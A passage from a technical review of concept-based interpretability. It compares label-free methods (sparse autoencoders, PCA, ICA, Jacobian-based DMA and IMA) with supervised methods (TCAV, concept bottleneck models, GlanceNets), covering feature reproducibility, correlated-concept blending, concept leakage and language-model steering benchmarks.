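Choosing the best of 312 attributes inflates every score, but this explains only part of the high random baseline. With 200 species and 312 independent attributes, a concept that was pure noise would typically reach a best correlation of about 0.2. Random directions in a trained embedding score higher because they also capture real differences between the birds. If the embedding varies mainly between dark and light birds, for example, most directions will partly reflect that difference and match one of the colour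 attributes.

The measure may also favor repeated concepts. If several concepts can be matched to the same attribute, 30 near-copies of one good direction score as well as 30 different concepts. PCA and ICA cannot return near-copies, because their component scores must be uncorrelated. This could partly explain why they do worse, though Leemann and colleagues suspect that PCA does worse because its directions must be perpendicular.

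Even the better matches are loose, since a correlation of 0.559 means that the concept and the attribute share about 31 per cent of the variance in their rankings of the species. One of DMA's concepts has white birds at one end and black birds at the other, which is easy to interpret. Another matches "nape colour: olive", but the five birds displayed at the olive end have annotated values of only 3 to 18 per cent. Leemann and colleagues found that the direction for the best concept separated species with low attribute values from those with high values, but ordered them poorly within each group. They think arbitrary annotations may be partly responsible, and say a refined benchmark is still needed.

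The theorem gives no guarantee here if the classifier stores more than 30 components. The experiment shows that DMA can return some interpretable directions from a realistic classifier, but it gives little evidence that they are better than random directions.

### Sparse autoencoders trained twice

In language models, researchers more often search for concepts with sparse autoencoders, and several groups have tested whether repeated training finds the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

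A feature in a sparse autoencoder has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which adds it back when the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

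Two autoencoders trained on Pythia shared only 42 per cent of their features. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the figure was 30 per cent. With seven more autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in one run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap between runs, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty on the total strength of the active features learned the same features across runs more often than TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Earlier studies had reported that more than 90 per cent of features were shared between runs on GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty.

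The threshold of 0.7 is also lenient. If "pumpkin" and "darkness" have perpendicular directions, the cosine between pure "pumpkin" and an equal blend of the two is 0.71, so two runs would count as agreeing even if one found the pure concept and the other found the blend. The similarities formed a high group and a low group, so many shared features probably agree much more closely than the threshold requires.

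People can often interpret the features that fail to reappear. In one Pythia run, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. An automated test gave this description a score of 0.865 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short fragments inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss concepts that another run finds, and a feature with a convincing description may not be reproducible.

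Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss function's many local minima, where training can stop. Squires and Ravikumar instead treat the differences as a failure of identifiability. Better optimisation should make the runs agree if one dictionary is best and training merely misses it, but it will not help if several dictionaries are equally good. The higher overlap after longer training partly supports Paulo and Belrose's explanation, but it does not show that the runs would eventually agree.

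A dictionary's size also affects which concepts it contains. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by moving features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one trained on the same model. Some features could replace similar ones in the smaller dictionary. Others improved its performance when added, so they must have carried information it lacked.

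Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the larger dictionary's decoder vectors and found that many of them broke down into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary. A larger dictionary therefore includes concepts that a small one leaves out, but it also contains features that are not elementary. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size that suits the task, or looking for other methods if the aim is to find a unique set of concepts.

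### How correlation distorts the features

Besides disagreeing between runs, sparse autoencoders can wrongly merge correlated features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that this happens when the dictionary is smaller than the number of true features. They studied it in toy models and in autoencoders trained on language models, and traced it to the reconstruction loss.

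A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose that "pumpkin" and "darkness" are each either present or absent, and that they add the perpendicular vectors d₁ and d₂ to the embedding. The dictionary has room for one feature, which switches on exactly when there is a pumpkin. The autoencoder approximates each embedding by a constant vector, plus the decoder vector w when the feature is on. The squared error is smallest when w equals the average embedding with a pumpkin minus the average embedding without one. If a fraction q of the pumpkin photographs and a fraction r of the others are dark, this gives

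w = d₁ + (q − r)d₂.

With q = 0.8 and r = 0.3, the decoder vector is d₁ + 0.5d₂, even though the feature detects pumpkins perfectly. Steering a model by adding this vector therefore adds half a unit of darkness along with each pumpkin. The darkness term disappears if darkness is equally common with and without pumpkins, and it becomes negative if pumpkins appear mostly in bright photographs.

Adding a separate feature for darkness lets pure vectors reconstruct the data perfectly, so blending no longer lowers the reconstruction loss. This agrees with Chanin and colleagues' finding that merging is worse in narrower dictionaries. They consider it almost certain that dictionaries for language models are too narrow and that the underlying features are correlated. They also suspect that merging is a core reason sparse autoencoders do worse than methods trained on labels.

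A wider dictionary cannot separate two features that always occur together (q is 1 and r is 0), because the data contain only the sum of their vectors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that reconstruction cannot reliably separate such features without additional assumptions.

Comparing runs would not reveal this error, because q and r come from the data and are the same for every random seed. Two runs could both return d₁ + 0.5d₂ and agree perfectly. The cosine between this result and the pure vector d₁ is still 0.89, well above the usual threshold.

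### More stable dictionaries

In 2026, researchers studied which features change between runs and how to make them more consistent. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them, but most features reappeared in either nearly all or almost none.

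They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Unstable features also responded more often to the surface form of the text, as automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9 per cent of them and 11.3 per cent of stable ones.

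The unstable features also had less effect on the language model. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off stable features in one test and, because unstable features are less active, four times as many unstable ones in another. Switching off the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and the model's prediction of the next token much more. The 25 per cent average failure rate is therefore less serious for someone who wants to explain most of a model's behaviour, but it may still be a problem for someone looking for a rare behaviour, which a rarely active feature might represent.

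Gerasimov and colleagues report that the individual directions of unstable features change between runs but together span much the same part of the activation space, so these features are not random noise. In a synthetic test, they confined some of the true features to a low-dimensional subspace, and the autoencoders recovered the subspace but not the individual features. ICA has a similar problem with two Gaussian components.

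The evidence from GPT-2 needs careful interpretation because the unstable features effectively fill about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, and even two unrelated subspaces of that size overlap considerably. As a more specific test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors in one run. It worked almost as well on other runs.

They then combined the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to start a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder and had more stable features. But further training also made some features less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions can be useful for reconstruction. The procedure cannot remove blends caused by correlation, because those are also reproducible.

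*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrains training so that the encoder and decoder vectors of every feature have an inner product of 1. The encoder should return a when a feature is active alone with strength a, and the activation in that case is a times the feature's decoder vector. In ordinary autoencoders, many features approximately meet this condition, but others have an inner product near zero and tend to be harder to interpret.

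With this constraint, TopK dictionaries of 65,000 features for the language model Gemma 2 2B agreed more closely between seeds throughout training. In smaller dictionaries with an L1 penalty, the share of features that never activate fell from about 20 per cent to nearly zero. Brzozowski and Chung also tested correlated concepts by training a classifier to predict a person's profession from the features, using data in which profession was correlated with gender. They then switched off the gender features and measured the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. Aligned training did better at every level of sparsity on Pythia-160M, but ordinary training did slightly better on Gemma when few features were active at once.

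The constraint does not solve the identifiability problem, at least in the linear setting. If D stores the components and D⁻¹ recovers them, each row of D⁻¹ has an inner product of 1 with the matching column of D. For any invertible matrix A, the rows of AD⁻¹ and the columns of DA⁻¹ meet the same condition, so every invertible linear blend of the components also satisfies the constraint. Aligned training may lead different runs to the same solution more often, but the constraint gives no reason to expect that solution to be the true one.

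Stability results also depend on how the runs begin. Brzozowski and Chung report that the archetypal autoencoder, an earlier method that ties its directions to representative points in the data, appeared stable because every run was given the same starting points. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which all started from the same seed. The results also depend on which features are compared. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) treats a feature as alive only if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors is above 0.1, which filters out features that collapsed during training.

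### Using Jacobians on larger models

DMA and IMA use information that sparse autoencoders ignore, so they might separate concepts that get blended together because they often co-occur. Leemann and colleagues did not test either method on text, and the largest network in their tests was the ResNet50 for birds.

Large vision models still take pixels as input, so both methods have a clear meaning for them. One obstacle is the amount of computation required. Calculating an exact Jacobian usually takes one backward pass through the network per embedding dimension, so the bird classifier needs 512 passes per image. The results with plain gradients on birds also suggest that noise would be a problem.

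For text, researchers would first have to decide what replaces a pixel. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. The coordinates of these vectors have no natural meaning, so treating each one as a pixel would be arbitrary. Rotating the vectors and adjusting the network to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged but could turn disjoint effects into overlapping ones.

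Another option is to treat each token as one pixel and add up a concept's influence on all of the token's coordinates. Two concepts would then be disjoint if they affected different words. Tense and sentiment would be disjoint in "she was happy", where tense depends on "was" and sentiment on "happy", but not in "she loved it", where "loved" carries both. A scientific topic can affect nearly every word in a passage, much as darkness affects nearly every pixel.

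IMA avoids part of this difficulty, because rotating the input coordinates does not affect orthogonality. The matrix it uses, J_f J_fᵀ, also has the same size for short and long texts. But the result still depends on the scale of each coordinate, and the text does not determine the correct scale.

Text is also discrete. No sentence lies between "she loved it" and "she loves it", so the derivative of the text with respect to tense does not exist. The network can process a vector halfway between "loved" and "loves", but no text produces that vector. Applying either theorem would therefore require a different definition of a faithful encoder.

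DMA and IMA, like ICA, cannot separate more concepts than the embedding has dimensions, whether the data are text or images. The activations of Llama 3 8B have 4,096 dimensions, while the dictionary that Paulo and Belrose trained on them has 131,000 features. If a model stores that many concepts, a Jacobian method would need a further assumption, such as sparsity.

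## Comparison with concepts learned from labels

If people have marked which images show a concept, researchers can look for that concept directly. The labels give it a name and fix in advance which concepts the explanation will contain. Researchers can also check the result directly by setting aside some labelled images and testing whether the concept's score predicts their labels.

### How the supervised methods work

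*Testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, explains an existing model in four steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as stripes, and random images for comparison.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the embeddings of the two sets apart. Its weights form the *concept activation vector*, which serves as the concept direction.
3. For each image of a class, such as zebra, calculate whether the class score rises when the embedding moves slightly along this direction.
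4. Report the share of images for which it rises.

A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes means that the zebra score rises for 90 per cent of the zebra images. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images and reject a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

*Concept bottleneck models*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, have two parts. The first predicts labelled concepts from the image, and the second predicts the class from those concepts alone. A user can correct a concept by hand and see how the prediction changes. *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to train the two parts. Independent training uses the true concept labels as inputs to the second part, while sequential training uses the first part's predictions. Joint training fits both parts at once and minimises the class error plus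 λ times the concept error. With a small λ, the concept scores can carry extra information that helps predict the class. This improves accuracy but makes it unclear whether a prediction rests on the named concepts.

*Concept whitening*, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, replaces one layer of a network. The new layer whitens the activations, as ICA does, then rotates them so that labelled examples of each concept score as high as possible on that concept's axis.

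*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) combines labels with a variational autoencoder. Some coordinates of the embedding are concepts, which feed a linear classifier, and the others only help to rebuild the image. The training loss penalizes poor reconstruction, wrong classes, and any difference between a concept and its label. Only some of the images need concept labels. A final step rejects images as unfamiliar if the network rebuilds them poorly or if their embeddings lie far from the typical embedding of every class.

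### Labels and dependent concepts

Consider again the encoder that stores height z₁ and weight z₂ as its two coordinates. Each has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. D is the identity matrix, so the correct direction for height is (1, 0). Suppose annotators label people as tall or short based only on height.

The simplest supervised direction is the average embedding of the tall people minus that of the short people. Tall people are heavier on average. If average weight rises in proportion to height, as it does for jointly Gaussian variables, the difference in weight is 0.8 times the difference in height. The direction is therefore (1, 0.8) up to scale, and its score is z₁ + 0.8z₂. This score correlates 0.96 with height and 0.94 with weight. It would do very well in a test on more people from the same population, although it responds to a gain in weight almost as much as to a gain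 in height.

The error can reverse an explanation. Suppose a classifier's score for some class is z₂, so height does not contribute to it. Moving the embedding along (1, 0.8) raises this score for everyone, so TCAV with this direction would give height a score of 1. Repeating the procedure with other examples would give the same result, because the error comes from the population, not the sample.

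Linear regression avoids the error by using the whole embedding to predict the label. Its weights are w = C⁻¹c, where C is the covariance matrix of the embeddings and c contains the covariance of each coordinate with the label. Here c is proportional to (1, 0.8), which is the first column of C, so w is proportional to (1, 0). Researchers often add a penalty λ on large weights, which changes the formula to w = (C + λI)⁻¹c and brings back part of the error.

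| Method | Direction found for height |
|---|---|
| Difference of class means | (1, 0.80) |
| Regression with λ = 1 | (1, 0.59) |
| Regression with λ = 0.1 | (1, 0.17) |
| Regression without a penalty | (1, 0) |

Unpenalised regression needs more labels when the concepts are dependent. Suppose the labels are estimates of height with random errors of variance σ². With n labels, the variance of the estimated coefficient for height is about σ²/(n(1 − r²)), where r is the correlation between height and body weight. Compared with uncorrelated concepts, the variance is 2.8 times as large at r = 0.8 and 10.3 times as large at r = 0.95. With 100 labels and σ = 1, the standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.17 and 0.32. The errors in the two coefficients also tend to have opposite signs. At r = 0.95, the estimated coefficients might be 0.68 for height and 0.30 for body weight, instead of 1 and 0. They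 would still predict the labels well because body weight partly substitutes for height.

More labels reduce random errors but not systematic ones. If annotators overestimate the height of heavy people, so that the labels follow z₁ + 0.3z₂, regression returns (1, 0.3) no matter how many labels it has.

With labels, a researcher can correct for the correlation between height and weight by choosing tall and short people with the same range of weights. The difference of class means is then (1, 0), because it depends on the correlation among the labelled examples, not the one in the model's training data. A label-free search lacks this remedy, but using it requires knowing in advance that weight is the concept to balance.

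Regression finds the direction that detects a concept, which can differ from the one that changes it. In the pumpkin example, adding the detecting direction, (1, −1), to an embedding raises the pumpkin component by 2 and lowers darkness by 1. Predicting the embedding from the labels recovers the direction that changes only the pumpkin, (1, 0), but this requires labels for darkness too. With pumpkin labels alone, the estimate includes some of the darkness direction whenever the two concepts are correlated.

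Concept whitening cannot recover height and weight, which are correlated, because it forces its scores to be uncorrelated, as ICA does. In this example, it uses the labels to select the closest uncorrelated pair from the comparison of PCA and ICA.

### Alignment with a person's concepts

Even a score that follows one component perfectly may mean nothing to the person reading the explanation. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) distinguishes the factors that generate the data from the concepts that a particular person uses. Many biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people think of its redness. A doctor can use the concept "intraepithelial", which most patients would not understand.

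They describe a game in which a person tries to transfer names from their own concepts to the machine's. The person has a knob for each concept they understand and watches the machine's scores as they turn it. If turning the "colour" knob changes one score in a way the person can follow, they can name that score "colour".

The machine's concepts are *aligned* with the person's if they meet two conditions. First, each machine concept depends on only one human concept, apart from independent noise, so changing only the other human concepts doesn't affect it. Second, its average score either always rises or always falls as that human concept increases. Several machine concepts may match the same human concept. For example, one may measure temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit.

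Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. Disentanglement alone is too weak, because it allows the relation between a concept and its score to be arbitrarily complicated. For example, a brightness score could be 2 for dark images, 3 for dim ones and 1 for bright ones. This score depends only on brightness, but someone adjusting it could not predict how the brightness would change.

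The recovery theorems for DMA and IMA meet both conditions with respect to the true components, because each score is a fixed multiple of one component. The theorems of Nguyen and Fu and of Simon and colleagues recover each component only up to an invertible function. They also meet both conditions for components that vary continuously over an interval, because a continuous invertible function on an interval must always rise or always fall. None of these theorems shows that the components are concepts a person uses.

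Some concepts belong together and can be mixed without harm. For example, a ball's position can be described by x and y coordinates or by a distance and an angle. Marconato and colleagues therefore define *block-wise* alignment, which allows mixing within a group of concepts but not between groups. The person must still be able to understand the map within each group. A group containing nose shape and sky colour would fail this test, and so might a complicated distortion of the ball's position, even an invertible one. Marconato and colleagues suggest user studies to find out which maps people can understand.

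Concepts can also cause one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so it should change the machine's scores for both temperature and colour, while repainting the metal should change only the colour score. Block-wise alignment guarantees this when a person changes the metal itself, but it doesn't guarantee that directly changing the machine's temperature score will also change its colour score. That requires the machine's concepts to have matching causal relations, which Marconato and colleagues treat as a separate condition.

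This difficulty does not arise when concepts are correlated but neither causes the other. If pumpkins and darkness occur together only because people photograph lanterns at night, changing one does not change the other, so the simple definition of alignment still applies.

### Concept leakage

A concept *leaks* if its score contains information about something the concept should not cover. Marconato and colleagues repeated an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a concept bottleneck model to recognise the concepts "4" and "5", using only images of those two digits. They then used the two concept scores to classify all the other digits as even or odd. Scores that did not leak should be useless for this, but the classifier was right about 64 per cent of the time.

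Their leakage measure is twice the distance between the accuracy and 50 per cent, which gives 28 per cent here. GlanceNets reduced leakage to about 2 per cent. This improvement came from the step that rejects unfamiliar images. The model had never seen the test digits, and this step caught about 85 per cent of them and gave them random labels. Without it, leakage was about 30 per cent, so the model's concepts were no purer than those of the bottleneck model.

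In their later paper, Marconato and colleagues define leakage for any label Y that depends only on factors outside the chosen concepts. They first set these outside factors independently of the chosen ones, so that an ordinary correlation between them does not count as leakage. The leakage Λ is then the improvement in log-likelihood when the best predictor of Y can use the concept scores M, compared with the best predictor that cannot. They prove that

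I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G; Y),

where G stands for the outside factors and I is the *mutual information*, the amount that one variable reveals about another. If the scores reveal anything about Y, there is leakage, and it can never exceed what the outside factors themselves reveal. For a label with two equally common values, the upper limit is 1 bit. An accuracy of 64 per cent on such a label implies leakage of at least 0.06 bits.

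Marconato and colleagues also prove that aligned concepts do not leak, but the class-means score z₁ + 0.8z₂ does. If height and weight are Gaussian and we assign weights independently of height, this "height" score still correctly predicts whether a person is above average weight about 71 per cent of the time. Measuring its accuracy on tall and short people from the original population would not detect this leak. A check with labels therefore needs examples that break the usual correlation, as well as held-out examples.

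### Comparisons on images

Kazhdan and colleagues compared concept bottleneck models with weakly supervised variational autoencoders, which learn from pairs of images that differ in only a few concepts. They used reduced versions of dSprites and Shapes3D with 36,864 and 14,000 images. Both methods needed labels for almost 40 per cent of the training images to predict the concepts with more than 60 per cent accuracy on average. The bottleneck models generally needed fewer labels, probably because they are trained directly to predict the concepts accurately.

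The autoencoders also favoured what Kazhdan and colleagues call "loud" concepts, which change the image a lot and so strongly affect the reconstruction error. When the researchers spread the objects' possible positions further apart, the autoencoders learned the other three concepts much less well. The change affected the bottleneck models far less. Label-free methods that start from an autoencoder's embedding could have the same problem, because no choice of directions can recover a concept that the encoder never stored.

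A third method in the comparison, *concept-based model extraction* (CME), uses only 500 labelled images to predict concepts from the hidden layers of an existing classifier. It predicted an object's shape well when the classifier's task was to name the shape, less well when the task was only to recognise hearts, and worse still when the task combined shape and size in a rule that hid their exact values. It reproduced the classifier's task accurately in all three cases. The low concept accuracy may therefore correctly reflect the classifier, which did not need those details for its task. Label-free discovery has the same limit, but without labels a researcher is less likely to notice that a concept is missing.

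Marconato and colleagues found that GlanceNets and bottleneck models both reached high alignment on dSprites and MPI3D with only 1 per cent of the images labelled, compared with the 40 per cent above. Part of the difference comes from the size of the datasets. One per cent of their dSprites training set is about 5,900 images, and 40 per cent of the reduced version is fewer than 15,000. The studies also used different measures.

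Across three datasets and five levels of labelling, GlanceNets were better aligned than bottleneck models in 13 of 15 cases, with similar classification accuracy. Their lead was at least 8 per cent on MPI3D and up to 15 per cent on dSprites. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it was almost 8 per cent with full labels, but both methods did poorly when only 1 per cent of the images had labels. Since both methods used the same labels, the gain came from also training GlanceNets to reconstruct images.

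Concept-based classifiers can also learn without concept labels. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) build one that learns a small set of on-off concepts, each with a vector that stores further detail. They train it to rebuild the image, predict the class and keep each concept's average activity near a chosen rate. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, they allowed only 30 concepts. Their model was up to 50 per cent more accurate than the worst label-free alternative and up to 17 per cent more accurate than the next best. Participants in a 72-person study also found its concepts easier to interpret than those of the other models.

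The leakage experiments contradict De Santis and colleagues' claim that supervised models always match human concepts. De Santis and colleagues also write that matching human concepts without labels is a major challenge, and their training loss illustrates this. Its alignment term only controls how often each concept is active. This allows dependent concepts, but a blend of concepts that is active as often as the intended concept would satisfy the term just as well.

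These image comparisons do not vary the correlation between concepts. The most direct evidence on dependence is still Mueller and colleagues' experiment on language models, where classifiers trained on labels did better than ordinary sparse autoencoders even when the concepts were strongly correlated.

### Comparisons on language models

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised directions with sparse autoencoders on 500 concepts taken from automatic descriptions of features in the Gemma Scope autoencoders. A language model wrote texts that contained each concept, and ordinary responses served as negative examples. The supervised methods were trained on 144 examples per concept. The tests also included harder negatives that used related words in a different sense.

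The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For the steering score, another language model judged whether the steered response contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

| Method | Use of the labels | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
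|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | To learn a direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | To learn a direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | To choose a feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | To learn weights for words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by description | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |

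Using labels to choose the autoencoder's feature closes about nine tenths of the gap in detection, so most of the autoencoders' poor result came from wrong or vague descriptions. Wu and colleagues accept that the descriptions are part of the cause. The test is also fairly easy, because counting words does almost as well as reading the model's activations.

The linear classifier detects concepts about as well as the difference of class means but steers much worse. This may be because a direction that detects a concept subtracts related concepts, as in the pumpkin example, so adding it to an embedding disturbs them. The difference of class means also benefited from negative examples that were ordinary responses. If two concepts had usually occurred together in the examples, the difference of class means would have mixed them.

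In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether features learned without labels improve classifiers trained on labeled data. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they trained some classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and others on up to 128 features selected from a sparse autoencoder. They then simulated a practitioner who picks the method that performs best on validation data, with and without the autoencoder among the options.

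With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner picked the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Having these already discovered concepts also brought no average gain when labels were scarce or one answer was rare. When labels were randomly wrong, logistic regression did better on the activations than on the autoencoder's features. The autoencoder classifiers also often did worse on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language. Readable features did help with diagnosis. A language model ranked them by relevance, and removing the least relevant ones improved two of these classifiers.

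*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) also tests sparse autoencoder features as concept detectors for images and text, using labels to pick the best feature for each concept. It suggests that the penalty on active features may weaken detection by reducing the contrast between the strongest and moderate responses.

Newer work improves the autoencoders' result on steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, named features with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. After removing rare tags and features with little influence on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches per site. With these names, steering on AxBench came close to fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of extra weights, but remained below prompting.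 Random features with their automatic descriptions steered about as badly as before.

This partly answers Wu and colleagues, but on an easier task. AxBench specifies a concept and requires a way to steer towards it, while Jørgensen and Hansen keep the concepts for which they found a good feature. Their result shows that some features learned without labels have the effects their names describe, but not that an autoencoder has a suitable feature for any concept a user might choose.

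### The case for each side

Labels can be expensive, especially when only experts can provide them. Expense is now less of a problem in language. Wu and colleagues paid less than 0.006 cents per generated example, so the 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent. But Marconato and colleagues warn that labels from online sources or language models can omit necessary concepts, mix different meanings of a word and miss what a particular expert means by it.

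Labels can also be systematically wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen note that a post about applying for a PhD may discuss Europe without having the tag "Europe". A feature that correctly detects Europe then seems wrong, so they had to adjust their matching score to allow for such cases.

The strongest reason to search without labels is that people can only label concepts they have thought of. A list of labels for jack-o-lanterns might contain "pumpkin", "candle" and "carved face" but not "darkness", which caused the mistake that Leemann and colleagues examined. A TCAV analysis with this list could not have found the cause, and might have attributed the mistake to a listed concept correlated with darkness. The label-free classifier of De Santis and colleagues found a concept for tree trunks in photographs of birds, although the dataset's attributes describe only the birds.

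Marconato and colleagues, by contrast, argue that label-free methods cannot guarantee interpretable concepts unless they make a suitable assumption, and that existing methods make incompatible assumptions. Some rely on clustering or PCA, others on sparse or perpendicular concepts, and others on similarity to training examples. None takes into account the concepts a particular person uses.

This objection applies only partly to DMA and IMA, because their assumptions are explicit and the consequences of those assumptions have been proved. However, the proofs concern the factors that generated the data, and it is hard to check whether the assumptions hold for real photographs. Someone must also name the resulting directions, and the AxBench results show how much can go wrong in naming them even when a usable feature exists.

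### Discovering first and labelling less

Researchers can combine the two approaches by discovering directions without labels and then using a few labels to name them. Marconato and colleagues estimate how many labels this saves. If a representation mixes ℓ on-off concepts arbitrarily, finding the correct map to human concepts can take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples, or 1,024 for ten concepts. If the representation is already aligned, the number grows only in proportion to ℓ.

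The saving in labels is much smaller when the encoder stores the concepts linearly. Without noise, regression can then recover all K directions from K labelled images with linearly independent embeddings. Label-free discovery still helps when the labels are noisy and the concepts are dependent. For example, if height and weight have a correlation of 0.8 and the random errors in 100 height labels have variance 1, regression estimates each coefficient with a standard error of 0.17. If a label-free method has already found the two correct directions, the researcher only has to choose the one whose scores correlate more strongly with the labels. For Gaussian components, this identifies the height direction in more than 98% of cases, and the direction stays exact. If the discovered directions are blends of the two concepts, however, the researcher will name a blend "height", and its correlation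 with the labels will make the name convincing.

GlanceNets use the labels during training instead, so they can correct the concepts as well as name them. Marconato and colleagues point out that other supervision, such as pairs of images or expert feedback, would also work. *CoLiDR* (2024) also builds on disentangled representations, but its set of concepts includes some without labels, which leaves room for concepts the annotators did not list.

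To reduce the work for experts, Marconato and colleagues suggest training on general-purpose labels first and then adjusting the model with a few labels from the person who will use it. The system could request labels only for the least aligned concepts, but nobody yet knows how to identify those concepts without a full set of labels.
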